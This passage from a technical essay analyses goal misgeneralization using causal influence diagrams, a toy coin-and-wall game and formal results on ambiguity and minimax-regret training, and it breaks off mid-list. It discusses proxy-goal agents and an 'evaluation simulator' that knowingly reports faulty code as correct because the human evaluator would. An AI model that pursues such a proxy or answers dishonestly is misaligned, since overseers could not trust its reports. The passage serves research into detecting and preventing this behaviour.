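The criteria take a utility as an input and provide no way to find one. In the coin game, we could choose Ũ by looking at a policy we had written ourselves, but this is harder with a real agent. Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to decide between "move right" and "move to the wall" for CoinRun. The choice matters because only an agent with the second goal has a reason to respond when the wall moves.

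Behaviour alone can't settle the question, because every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility. Let π be any such policy in the coin game, and define

U_π = 1 if D = π(G, W), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 in every context, which is the maximum, so π is optimal. A policy that departs from π in any context with positive probability gets less than 1 on average. In deployment all nine contexts have positive probability, so π is the only optimal policy there. The same proof works without coins or walls, in any model with one decision, provided that the utility may depend on everything the agent observes.

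Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the same construction to show that it is hard to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, combined with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, reproduces any policy. So does the negative of that reward, combined with a planner that always takes the lowest. They also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So if we don't know how well an agent plans, its policy doesn't rule out any goal. They argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

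The "third position" policy shows how this affects the repair. Its U_π has a fairly natural description. It equals 1 if the coin, the wall and the agent are all in the same position or all in different positions. The agent is flawless by this standard, scoring 1 in both training and deployment. In deployment, both the coin and the wall have response incentives, since moving either one changes what the agent does.

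Earlier, we could tell the wall-following agent from 63 others with the same regret because it earned 1 under a second utility. But each of the other 63 also earns 1 under its own U_π. If any utility may go in the node, all 64 agents count as competently pursuing a wrong goal, so calling one of them competent no longer distinguishes it from the rest.

The incentive verdicts also become uninformative. Because π is the only policy that is optimal for U_π in deployment, "every optimal policy responds to the wall" just means that π responds to the wall. The analyst needs to know what π does in all nine contexts before she can write down U_π, so she learns nothing new from the analysis.

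The substitution regains some content if the analyst restricts which utilities count as goals, for example to those that depend only on the agent's position and the position of one object. Following the wall is still the only optimal policy for one such goal, Ũ. The "third position" policy is optimal only for utilities that are indifferent to what the agent does, and every policy is optimal for those. This is because, for any wall position, the policy goes to each of the three positions as the coin varies, so a utility based on the wall would have to value all three equally for the policy to be optimal. The same holds for a utility based on the coin. This result looks right, but it comes from the restriction, and the incentive criteria give no reason to choose that restriction over another.

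Utilities do have some content. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an example with two states and two actions, and therefore four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to rank these policies from worst to best, and only 12 agree with any reward function. If we knew how an agent ranked several policies, we could rule out some goals. But we observe only the policy a trained agent follows, and each of the four ranks first under some reward function.

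### Making the policy a variable

The training process is a better candidate for a maximizer of U. It adjusts a policy to raise U on the training levels, and in the coin game it succeeds completely. Modeling this requires the policy to be a variable that depends on the training environment. But in an ordinary causal influence diagram, the policy is a function that the analyst inserts at the decision node, and no arrow leads into the policy itself.

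*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) supplies the missing arrows with *mechanised* graphs. These give every node in the original diagram one new parent, called its mechanism variable. The mechanism variable stands for the policy if the node is a decision, and for how the node gets its value from its other parents if it is a chance or utility node. Arrows from other mechanism variables into the policy show which features of the environment the agent's choice of policy depends on.

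*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it a 0.3 chance. The mechanisms for slipping and for placing the cheese both have arrows into the mouse's policy, because the best policy depends on both.

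The graph separates two kinds of change. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, that is an intervention on a mechanism. The mouse adapts by going left, which keeps its chance of getting the cheese at 0.7. If someone instead puts the cheese on the left in one trial after the mouse has settled on going right, that is an intervention on an ordinary variable. The mouse can't adapt to it, and gets the cheese only if it slips, which has probability 0.25. Response incentives concern the second kind of change, to which the decision can respond but the policy can't.

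### What counts as an agent

Kenton and colleagues use such graphs to define agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat already on the wall would also carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. So the thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

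Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but they generally don't count the learned policy, which stays frozen after training. By this definition, the trained CoinRun network isn't an agent. It reacts to each obstacle, but it wouldn't revise its policy if moving right began to have some other effect. This doesn't contradict the experiments, since Shah and colleagues require only that a model's behaviour be consistent with a goal. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, however, the place to look for an objective is the training process.

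Their paper includes an algorithm for finding objectives by experiment. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the policy changes. To tell ends from means, she then cuts a variable off from everything it affects. If the policy still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism, the variable is a utility. The mouse still adapts to changes in how the cheese pays off, but it stops adapting to changes in the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

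The algorithm does not recover Ũ, the wall-following agent's own goal, from either the frozen policy or the training process. No change of mechanism alters the frozen policy, so the algorithm finds no agent and no utility there. When applied to the training process, it finds U, since training with a different reward, such as one for avoiding the coin, would produce a different policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. If essentially the same causal model as the mouse example is drawn without mechanism variables, their algorithm finds no agent in it. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that whether the algorithm labels a variable as a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the modeller included. These are serious problems for a definition of agency, but they matter less for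 the repair, which needs only an arrow from the training environment to the policy, however those two nodes are labelled.

### Two coins and one policy

To draw the coin game in this way, we need two copies of it, because the coin's mechanism differs between training and deployment. Each copy has its own layout, coin, wall, decision and utility, and each of these except the decision has its own mechanism. The coin's mechanism puts the coin next to the wall in the training copy and in a random position in the deployment copy. A single policy node has arrows to both decisions, since the agent keeps its policy after training. The training mechanisms have arrows into the policy node, but the deployment mechanisms don't, because training is over before they take effect.

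Kenton and colleagues begin in much the same way when they model a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. They draw two rounds and let the policy in the second depend on what happened in the first. Then they merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that intervening on a merged mechanism changes both rounds. Merging is convenient when the environment stays the same, but in the coin game it would hide the problem, because the coin mechanism would have to be the same in training and deployment.

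The arrow from the training coin's mechanism belongs in the graph. Hammond and colleagues count a mechanism as relevant to a policy if changing that mechanism alone can change which policies the agent might choose. When the coin is always next to the wall in training, 729 deterministic policies are optimal. If training placed the coin independently of the wall, all nine contexts would occur, and only the coin-following policy would be optimal. The layout's mechanism is also relevant, because if every training level had the layout "left", only one context would occur, and 3^8 = 6,561 policies would be optimal. Changing the coin's mechanism in deployment changes none of these sets. It changes only the chosen policy's score, and the wall-following agent's U falls from 1 to 1/3.

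The mechanised graph improves on the ordinary diagram, where incentive analysis treated training and deployment as separate problems and worked out the optimal policies anew for each. The mechanised graph shows a policy that was optimal under one coin mechanism now acting under another, so its low score is not paradoxical. It also shows that developers can influence the policy by varying where the coin appears in training. This fits the CoinRun result, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made a large difference.

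Arrows between mechanisms can also reveal errors in ordinary incentive analysis. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed fixing the recommender system by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Kenton and colleagues point out that this fix may fail if developers train the model on past data about users. Users' reactions to recommendations then affect the model, the model affects the reward, and the reward affects the policy. As a result, the system may adapt to how its recommendations change people's opinions, even though the original diagram shows no incentive to do so.

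They conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of the non-decision variables. Everitt and colleagues put the advice slightly differently in their forum post, saying that no other mechanism should adapt to the intervention. The coin game passes this test because the developers fix how the layout, coin, wall and utility get their values, and nothing else in the model affects those mechanisms. Incentive analysis still can't identify the wall-following agent, because the test guards against a specified utility that changes with its environment, not against an agent that has learned another utility.

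### Which of the tied policies?

The arrow from training to the policy shows that the policy depends on the training environment, but not which of the 729 optimal policies the agent ends up with. Hammond and colleagues leave this open on purpose. Their graphs include *rationality relations*, which list the policies an agent might choose for each setting of the mechanisms that its choice depends on. Each list must contain at least one policy and may contain many. Under the best-response relation, which allows any policy that maximizes expected utility, the list for the coin game's training environment contains all 729 policies and random mixtures of them.

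Asking whether every policy on the list responds to the wall is the same as asking whether the wall has a response incentive in training. The wall still has no such incentive after mechanisms are added.

Kenton and colleagues need each agent to choose a single policy, so they assume that agents optimize expected utility in every decision context and break any remaining ties by a fixed order of preference over policies.

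In the coin game, the result depends mostly on the assumption about contexts. Read literally, the assumption covers the six contexts in which the coin and the wall are apart, even though these never occur in training. U depends only on the coin and the decision, so going to the coin is the only best decision in those contexts too. An agent that satisfies the assumption therefore follows the coin, and its goal cannot misgeneralize in this game. The arrow from the training coin's mechanism to the policy also disappears, because the agent would follow the coin wherever it was placed during training. The assumption may suit an agent that knows U and works out what to do in each situation, but it doesn't suit a network that learns only from the rewards it receives, because such a network gets no feedback about contexts that never occur in training.

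If we require optimality only in the contexts that occur, the 729 policies are tied again, and the order of preference decides between them. We get the agent that the developers wanted if the order puts coin-following first, or the agent that fails if it puts wall-following first. Kenton and colleagues introduce the order so that agents don't switch policies for no reason, but they don't specify it.

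Rationality relations can describe the failure without using best responses. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that choose any policy within ε of the best, agents that act at random, and agents that minimize their utility. A modeller could also write a relation that returns the wall-following policy whenever the coin and the wall coincide throughout training, and the coin-following policy otherwise. This model would correctly predict an average U of 1/3 in deployment, but the modeller could write the relation only if she already knew what training would produce.

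A modeller could also include the training algorithm in the model and use it to select the policy. Hammond and colleagues contrast their approach with an older framework, *settable systems*, in which the modeller specifies the procedures that agents use to choose actions and to select one equilibrium from several. With enough detail, a model of this kind could determine which of the 729 policies training produces, but the modeller would need the facts about the network and its training algorithm that incentive analysis was designed to do without.

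## How can goal misgeneralization be defined in a causal influence diagram?

A definition of goal misgeneralization only has to specify which agents count as misgeneralizing. It can therefore take the agent as an input, and we don't need to predict which of the tied policies training will produce.

Researchers who work with causal influence diagrams took some years to define goal misgeneralization in one. At the end of a 2023 forum post, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues promised to examine misgeneralization closely in the next post. When a reader asked where it was, Everitt replied that its content would largely come from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). But that paper assumes knowledge of the agent's utility, so it does not cover an agent that has learned the wrong utility. Friedl and colleagues gave a definition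 in 2026, and the coin game uses their treatment of distribution shifts.

### A policy for every distribution

As before, a distribution shift is an intervention on the model. M_σ denotes the model M after a shift σ. In training, σ changes nothing, and in the coin game's deployment, σ makes the coin and the wall independent.

A policy specifies what an agent does given each observation. Friedl and colleagues define the agent as a *policy oracle*, a map Γ that returns a policy Γ(σ) for every shift σ. Richens and Everitt also use policy oracles in their proofs. They point out that a policy oracle specifies which policy the agent follows after a shift, but not how the agent acquired it. The developers may have retrained the agent on data from the new environment, told it what had changed, or done neither.

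The agents in the coin game stop learning after training and have no information about a shift except what they see in each level, so their maps are constant. The wall-following agent, Γ_W, returns "follow the wall" for every shift, and the coin-following agent, Γ_C, returns "follow the coin". But a map need not be constant. An agent that could tell the two environments apart might follow the coin in training and always go left in deployment. No single policy does both, because the two behaviors conflict when the coin and the wall are together on the right.

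An agent Γ is *robustly capable* on a set S of distributions, with respect to some utility, if Γ(σ) is an optimal policy for that utility in M_σ for every σ in S. Γ_C is optimal for U and Γ_W is optimal for Ũ wherever the developers place the two objects. With respect to U, Γ_W is robustly capable on the training distribution but not on the deployment distribution.

### What goes into training

Friedl and colleagues also model the process that produces the agent. The developers start with an environment, a set of variables they can observe, and a set S of distributions on which they can train. Their *training strategy* consists of an objective, a sampling procedure and an algorithm.

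The objective is the utility U, which may depend only on variables that the developers observe. The sampling procedure builds a dataset by choosing distributions from S and policies for the agent to try, then recording the observed variables and the utility. The algorithm takes an initial agent and the dataset and returns a trained agent.

In the coin game, S contains only records from the training distribution. A typical record might show the coin on the left, the wall on the left, the agent on the right, and a utility of 0. However many records the developers collect, the coin will be next to the wall in all of them. If they had rewarded the agent for reaching the wall instead of the coin, every recorded utility would have been the same.

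### Ambiguous in training, divergent elsewhere

A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between utilities U and Ũ if they have the same set of optimal policies for every σ in S. The coin game meets this condition because the same 729 deterministic policies (and mixtures of them) are optimal for both utilities in training.

The condition compares only optimal policies, so it can hold between utilities that would produce different records. Suppose a goal of being near the wall gives 1 at the wall, 1/2 one position away and 0 two positions away. It has the same 729 optimal policies in training as U. But if the agent goes to the middle when both objects are on the left, U gives 0 and the nearness goal gives 1/2. An algorithm that checked candidate goals against the recorded utilities could therefore reject the nearness goal but not Ũ.

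In another respect, the condition is too strict. Suppose some training levels contain a wall but no coin. U is 0 in those levels whatever the agent does, so every decision is optimal for U, while Ũ still favours the wall. The two sets of optimal policies now differ, so the environment is no longer ambiguous by the definition. Yet the wall-following agent is still optimal for U throughout training and misses the coin in deployment. Requiring only that every policy optimal for Ũ in training is also optimal for U would include this case.

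Ambiguity in training would be harmless if the two goals led to similar results everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add the condition that Ũ *substantially diverges* from U, which means that under some shift, every policy that maximizes Ũ is very suboptimal for U. In deployment, following the wall is the only policy that maximizes Ũ, and it achieves a U of 1/3, where the maximum is 1. Its regret equals the fraction of levels in which the coin and the wall are apart, which is 2/3 in deployment and would be 1 under a shift that always separated them.

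The word "every" excludes goals that don't favor any policy over another. If a utility is always 0, every policy is optimal, including coin-following as well as wall-following, so the utility doesn't substantially diverge from U. "Very suboptimal" is less precise, because Friedl and colleagues write it as ≪ and give no threshold. It is no more exact than the "low" reward that Langosco and colleagues require.

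### The definition

With these pieces in place, an agent trained on U and S *goal misgeneralizes* on a set S′ of new distributions if it meets two conditions:

- In training, it is robustly capable on S with respect to U.
- On the new distributions, it is robustly capable on S′ with respect to some other utility Ũ, but its policies are very suboptimal for U.

The wall-following agent meets both conditions if a regret of 2/3 counts as very suboptimal. The coin-following agent fails the condition for new distributions because it is optimal for U there. An agent that picks positions at random has the same deployment regret as the wall-following agent, but it fails the training condition because it earns only 1/3 in training.

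Unlike the incentive criteria, the definition distinguishes the coin-following agent from the wall-following one, because it takes Γ as an input along with the model and U. It still relies on optimal policies, but it applies optimality to a given agent and allows the utility to differ between training and deployment.

Whether an agent misgeneralizes also depends on S′. The wall-following agent doesn't misgeneralize under a shift that puts both objects in the middle of every level, because it always gets the coin there.

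### From ambiguity to a possible failure

Friedl and colleagues use the definition to prove a general result (Lemma 1). Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and that training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ. Then the strategy may output an agent that goal misgeneralizes on distributions outside S.

The proof constructs such an agent.

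1. Take an agent that is robustly capable with respect to Ũ under every shift, and whose model of the world is correct apart from the utility. In the coin game, Γ_W can play this part, because it earns the maximum Ũ wherever the objects are.
2. On each training distribution, this agent's policy is optimal for Ũ. By ambiguity, the policy is optimal for U too. The agent is therefore robustly capable on S with respect to U, which is the training condition.
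3. By divergence, there is a shift under which every policy that maximizes Ũ is very suboptimal for U. The agent follows one of those policies, so it meets the condition on new distributions. This shift can't belong to S, because on S the policies that maximize Ũ also maximize U.
4. The training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and this is one of them.

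The agent in the proof has an accurate model of the world, so its failure does not come from ignorance. The proof uses only one direction of the ambiguity, that a policy optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, so the lemma also holds for the version of the coin game with empty levels.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that training may output *any* robustly capable agent. Given that premise, we need only find one bad agent that training could output. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, "for all the developers know", the algorithm may output either. In their example of a strategy that is not indifferent, training continues until the agent passes a capability threshold that only one of the two agents would pass. Such a threshold wouldn't distinguish the agents in the coin game, because both get a perfect score in training.

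The premise concerns what developers can rule out, not how training works. CoinRun training consistently produced agents that ran to the end of the level. Developers who didn't know about that tendency couldn't have ruled out such an agent, so the premise held for them. The premise would be false for developers who knew that their network could not detect walls, even if the environment, objective and data were the same.

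"May" therefore does not indicate how likely an outcome is. The lemma gives the same result whether a training method produces a wall-following agent once in a million runs or every time.

### Correct feedback and dishonest answers

Friedl and colleagues developed these definitions for the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't observe. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes be honest but wrong.

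Developers can't usually observe what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, the truthful policies are exactly the honest ones. This leaves open whether an agent that is honest about the questions developers can check will also be honest about the others.

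In the paper's example, an agent is trained to judge whether snippets of computer code are correct. A human engineer evaluates each training snippet, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if its verdict matches the engineer's and 0 otherwise. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training snippets, two goals fit the training equally well: to give the correct verdict, and to give the verdict that the engineer would give. The correct verdict corresponds to the coin and the engineer's verdict to the wall. Later, the agent has to judge adversarial snippets with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, and on these the two verdicts differ.

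Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the second goal an *evaluation simulator*. It may know that a snippet is faulty but call it correct because the engineer would. They prove in Theorem 5.2 that if the evaluator never errs in training but does err on some distribution outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To do so, they show that the two goals are ambiguous in training and substantially diverge elsewhere, then apply Lemma 1. The theorem therefore has the same limits as the lemma. The "impossibility" in the paper's title refers to guaranteeing honesty through such training, and developers might still obtain an honest agent.

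If the evaluator makes errors in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because honest answers lose utility whenever the evaluator is wrong. The fault is in the specified utility, as with the score in Coast Runners, and ordinary incentive analysis can find it.

The case of a perfect training record fits the definition of goal misgeneralization less neatly than the coin game does. The definition measures failure against the training objective. If that objective is "match the engineer's verdict", the evaluation simulator is optimal for it on the adversarial snippets too, and the honest agent departs from it. The simulator counts as misgeneralizing only if U rewards correct verdicts. The proof of Theorem 5.2 assigns the labels this way. This choice is reasonable because the developers wanted correct verdicts and the feedback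 never contradicted them. But the training data can't justify it, because the two objectives gave the same rewards throughout training.

### When the utility is given

Before Friedl and colleagues, the main formal result about agents under distribution shift was Richens and Everitt's proof that an agent which adapts well enough to a large set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Suppose we know the agent's utility and can see which policy it follows under every mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable's value without reference to any other variable. If all those policies are optimal, then in almost all environments that satisfy two assumptions, we can work out the causal graph and the joint distribution over the variables that affect the utility. If the policies have a regret of at most δ, we can work out an approximate model, whose error grows linearly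 with δ when δ is small.

For example, suppose a coin is on the right with probability p and otherwise on the left, and an agent has to choose a side without seeing it. An experimenter wants to find p by watching the agent. She announces that she will leave the coin alone with probability q and otherwise put it on the left. The coin is then on the right with probability qp, so an agent that wants only the coin goes right when qp is more than 1/2. If p is 0.6, the agent switches sides at q = 5/6, and the experimenter computes p = 1/(2q) = 0.6. By repeating the procedure with other variables held at different values, she can find out which of them affect the coin.

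The calculation depends on her knowing what the agent values. Suppose the agent has instead learned to value a coin on the right at 1.5 and a coin on the left at 1. It switches when 1.5qp = 1 − qp, which happens at q = 2/3. If the experimenter still assumes that the agent values both sides equally, she will wrongly compute p = 0.75. Without any intervention, both agents would go right, so she could not have told them apart by their behaviour in the original environment.

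Richens and Everitt state the assumption and exclude shifts that change the utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, likewise presents the method for an agent whose utility is known. Later work has relaxed other parts of the theorem. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, tests agents with bets, such as whether an action will lead to a given state more than k times in n attempts. When the agent observes the environment fully, low average regret over the bets is enough to recover roughly how the environment responds to actions, even if the agent randomizes. But the experimenter chooses the bets and sets them as the agent's goals. Nayebi also remarks that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Training in the coin game never tests the distinction between the coin and the wall.

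Richens and Everitt assume that the utility U is known and that the agent has low regret for U under *all* mixtures of local interventions. Deployment in the coin game is one of these mixtures, because it sets the coin and the wall to one of the nine pairs of positions, chosen at random. An agent with a regret of 2/3 in deployment doesn't meet a demanding regret bound, so the theorem's assumptions exclude goal misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be optimal for U only on the training distributions and allow it to pursue a different utility elsewhere.

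This change removes the guarantee about the agent's goal but keeps the one about its knowledge. If an agent is robustly capable for Ũ under all the shifts, the theorem applies with Ũ in the utility node, so the agent must have learned an accurate model of whatever affects Ũ. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model of the environment is enough to find optimal policies for any utility defined on its variables, so an agent with an excellent model can pursue a proxy goal as effectively as the intended one. Observers who don't know the agent's utility can also predict less about its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) lets the agent's utility differ from U, but assumes that the two remain correlated after the shift in order to bound the agent's behaviour.

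The theorem about causal models does not apply to the coin game, because the game violates one of the theorem's two assumptions. That assumption, *domain dependence*, requires that the best policy change with the distribution of the environment. An agent that sees the coin can follow it under every distribution, so it never needs to know how the coin got there. If the developers hid the coin and left the wall visible, the best policy would depend on how the two were related, and the assumption would hold. The other assumption, that the decision does not affect the utility through the environment, holds in both versions. Lemma 1 needs neither assumption, because its proof requires only an agent that is optimal for Ũ.

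### Which agents the definition admits

The definition's only restriction on Ũ is that it differ from U, so it includes agents that it presumably should exclude. For example, an agent that goes to the third position whenever the coin and the wall differ meets the training condition. It also meets the other condition, because it is always optimal for U_π, the utility that rewards whatever its policy does.

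Even a utility that is always 0 satisfies the wording. All policies are optimal for it, so any agent that does well in training and then fails badly would count as misgeneralizing. That would include the agent of Shah and colleagues that got stuck with its view upside down, although that was a failure of capability. Requiring Ũ to diverge substantially from U, as Lemma 1 does, would exclude the constant utility but not U_π. Excluding U_π would take a further restriction, such as the earlier limit to goals that depend only on the positions of the agent and one object.

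The definition also doesn't require Ũ to be related to training. For example, the agent that follows the coin in training and always goes left in deployment is optimal for U in training. In deployment, it is optimal for the goal of being on the left and loses 2/3 of the available U. It therefore meets both conditions, although going left was never a proxy for getting the coin. One might want a separate name for an agent that recognizes a new environment and changes its behaviour. The definition could exclude such agents by requiring them to be robustly capable with respect to Ũ in training as well.

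Although the definition is permissive about goals, it requires exactly optimal behavior. An agent that follows the wall but goes somewhere else one time in a hundred earns 0.99 in training instead of 1, so it isn't robustly capable with respect to U. It isn't optimal for Ũ in deployment either. The CoinRun agents played well but not perfectly, and they retained some interest in coins, so on a strict reading the best-known example of goal misgeneralization doesn't satisfy the definition. Friedl and colleagues use a bound on regret when they relate honesty to truthfulness, but not when they define robust capability.

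A tiny change in the training levels can also remove the ambiguity. If the coin and the wall were apart in one training level in a million, and all six arrangements that separate them were possible, coin-following would be the only optimal policy for U and wall-following the only one for Ũ. The two utilities would no longer be ambiguous, so Lemma 1 would not apply, even though the wall-following agent would lose only a millionth of its expected utility in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead allows training to include a small share of levels that distinguish the two goals.

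## What changes when training is only approximately optimal?

Suppose the developers of the coin game separate the coin from the wall in 2% of training levels. The coin's function now puts it next to the wall with probability 0.98 and otherwise in one of the other two positions. The six arrangements that separate the coin from the wall are equally likely. The rest of the game stays the same.

Following the coin still earns 1 in training, but following the wall now earns only 0.98. All nine contexts occur, so coin-following is the only optimal policy. The training model therefore has a response incentive on the coin, and an analyst who assumes training finds an exact optimum would expect the agent to go to the coin in deployment too. But real training usually stops short of the optimum, and following the wall earns only 0.02 less.

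### A small loss brings back the ties

We can model imperfect training by allowing any *ε-optimal* policy, meaning one whose expected utility is within ε of the best. If ε is 0.02, a deterministic policy must go to the shared position whenever the coin and the wall are together, because missing the coin in any one of those three contexts lowers expected utility by about 0.33. It can do anything in the other six contexts, since their total probability is 0.02. The ε-optimal deterministic policies are therefore the same 729 that were exactly optimal when the coin was always next to the wall.

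A smaller margin allows fewer policies. Each of the six arrangements that separate the objects has probability 1/300, so if ε is 0.01, a policy can miss the coin in at most three of them. That leaves 233 policies and excludes wall-following, which misses the coin in all six.

One could redefine a response incentive to require that every ε-optimal policy respond to the variable. With ε at 0.02, neither the coin nor the wall would have a response incentive, because coin-following and wall-following are both ε-optimal and each ignores the object the other follows. The revised definition would no longer lead the analyst to expect coin-following, but like the original, it would give the same result whichever of the two policies the agent has learned.

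### Levels that distinguish the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses this situation for reinforcement learning in general. It starts with a set of *levels*, each of which fixes all the starting conditions that can vary between episodes. In the coin game, a level specifies the positions of the coin and the wall, so there are nine levels. The agent can see which level it is in. Training and deployment draw from the same levels with different probabilities.

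A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal Ũ in that level is also optimal for U. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for Ũ there loses more than C under U. The three levels with the coin next to the wall are non-distinguishing. In the other six, following the wall loses 1, so they are C-distinguishing for any C below 1, such as 0.9. Some games also have levels of neither kind, where a policy that is optimal for Ũ can lose something under U, but never more than C.

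The two goals can have different optimal policies on a non-distinguishing level. The definition therefore covers a level with a wall but no coin, which Friedl and colleagues' definition of ambiguity left out.

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. In the coin game, α is 0.02 and β is 2/3. The paper mainly studies shifts where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

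A utility that is always 0 can't be the proxy in such a shift, because every policy is optimal for it, including policies that miss the coin when it is next to the wall. All nine levels would then be distinguishing, so α could not be smaller than β.

### What near-optimal training permits

The standard objective in reinforcement learning is to maximize expected utility over a fixed distribution of training levels. Theorem 1 of the paper concerns policies that are ε-optimal for this objective. If U and Ũ both range from 0 to 1 and α is at most ε, then there is a policy that

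- is ε-optimal for U in training,
- is exactly optimal for Ũ in deployment, and
- loses more than βC under U in deployment.

The proof constructs this policy level by level, which is possible because the agent can see the level. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy follows a behavior that is optimal for Ũ but loses more than C under U, which exists by definition. In every other level, it follows any behavior that is optimal for Ũ. In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the margin ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

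In the coin game, the proof constructs the wall-following policy. When α and ε are both 0.02, this policy loses 0.02 in training, which is just within the margin. In deployment it loses 2/3, or about 0.667, and the bound βC is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

The theorem also covers the original coin game, where α is 0. Wall-following is then permitted even if ε is 0, because it is exactly optimal in training.

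The condition that α be at most ε is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the worst case, in which pursuing the proxy loses all the utility in a distinguishing level. Some proxies lose much less. In the toy version of Keys and Chests, an agent that takes all six keys gets 2.4 instead of 2.7, a loss of 1/9 when utility is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.02, this agent would still be ε-optimal if levels with too many keys made up 18% of training.

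Langosco and colleagues found that a real network can keep relying on a proxy despite a lot of contrary experience. They trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it placed at random in a region around that corner. The agent generalized better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner presumably lost the agent little reward when the cheese was always nearby.

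### Training on the worst levels

As a remedy, the paper proposes changing the training objective to *minimax expected regret*. For each policy, a hypothetical adversary that knows the policy picks the distribution of levels on which the policy's expected regret is highest. The objective is to make this worst-case regret as small as possible.

By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal for U in deployment. The proof takes three steps:

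1. The policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret, because the adversary could have picked the deployment distribution.
2. The smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve is 0, because an agent that sees the level can do what is best in each one.
3. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and so is its regret in deployment.

In the coin game, the wall-following agent has a worst-case regret of 1, because the adversary can choose to use only levels that separate the coin from the wall. The minimax objective therefore rules it out for any ε below 1. This holds whether such levels make up 2% of training or one in a million, because α does not appear in the theorem. With ε at 0.02, coin-following is the only deterministic policy that passes, though some randomizing policies also pass, such as one that follows the coin 98% of the time and the wall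 otherwise.

Ũ does not appear in the proof, so Theorem 2 also excludes the agent that goes to the third position when the objects are apart, and any agent that fails through incompetence. This is useful to developers because they don't have to know which proxy their agent might learn. But they can't use the theorem to test whether a particular failure is goal misgeneralization.

If training found a minimax policy, incentive analysis would become more reliable in deployment, because the agent would be close to optimal for U there, as the incentive definitions assume. In the coin game, a deterministic agent of this kind would respond to the coin, as the deployment model's response incentive implies.

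The paper also proves a converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every possible distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Developers who want protection against all such shifts therefore need a policy that meets the minimax condition, although they might find one with another training method. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

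Having the adversary pick the levels where the agent earns least does not work if some levels are unwinnable. Suppose the coin game had a tenth level in which the coin was out of reach. Every policy would earn 0 there and so have the same worst-case utility, and the objective would give no reason to prefer coin-following over wall-following. Regret avoids this problem, because an agent that earns 0 where no policy could earn more has no regret there.

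The experimenters tried such return-minimizing adversaries in a maze game. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents didn't learn to perform well even on ordinary levels.

### Mazes with rare distinguishing levels

The main experiments compare the two objectives in three maze games, where the agent is a mouse on a 13 × 13 grid. In *Cheese in the Corner*, U rewards reaching the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the proxy is to reach a dish, which plays the same role as the wall in the coin game. The third game is a version of *Keys and Chests*. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

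The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison. They tested every agent on levels from the generator for distinguishing levels. (A few of these levels don't distinguish the goals, for instance because walls block the way to the cheese.) The three training methods were:

- *Domain randomization*, the standard method, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution and trains on them.
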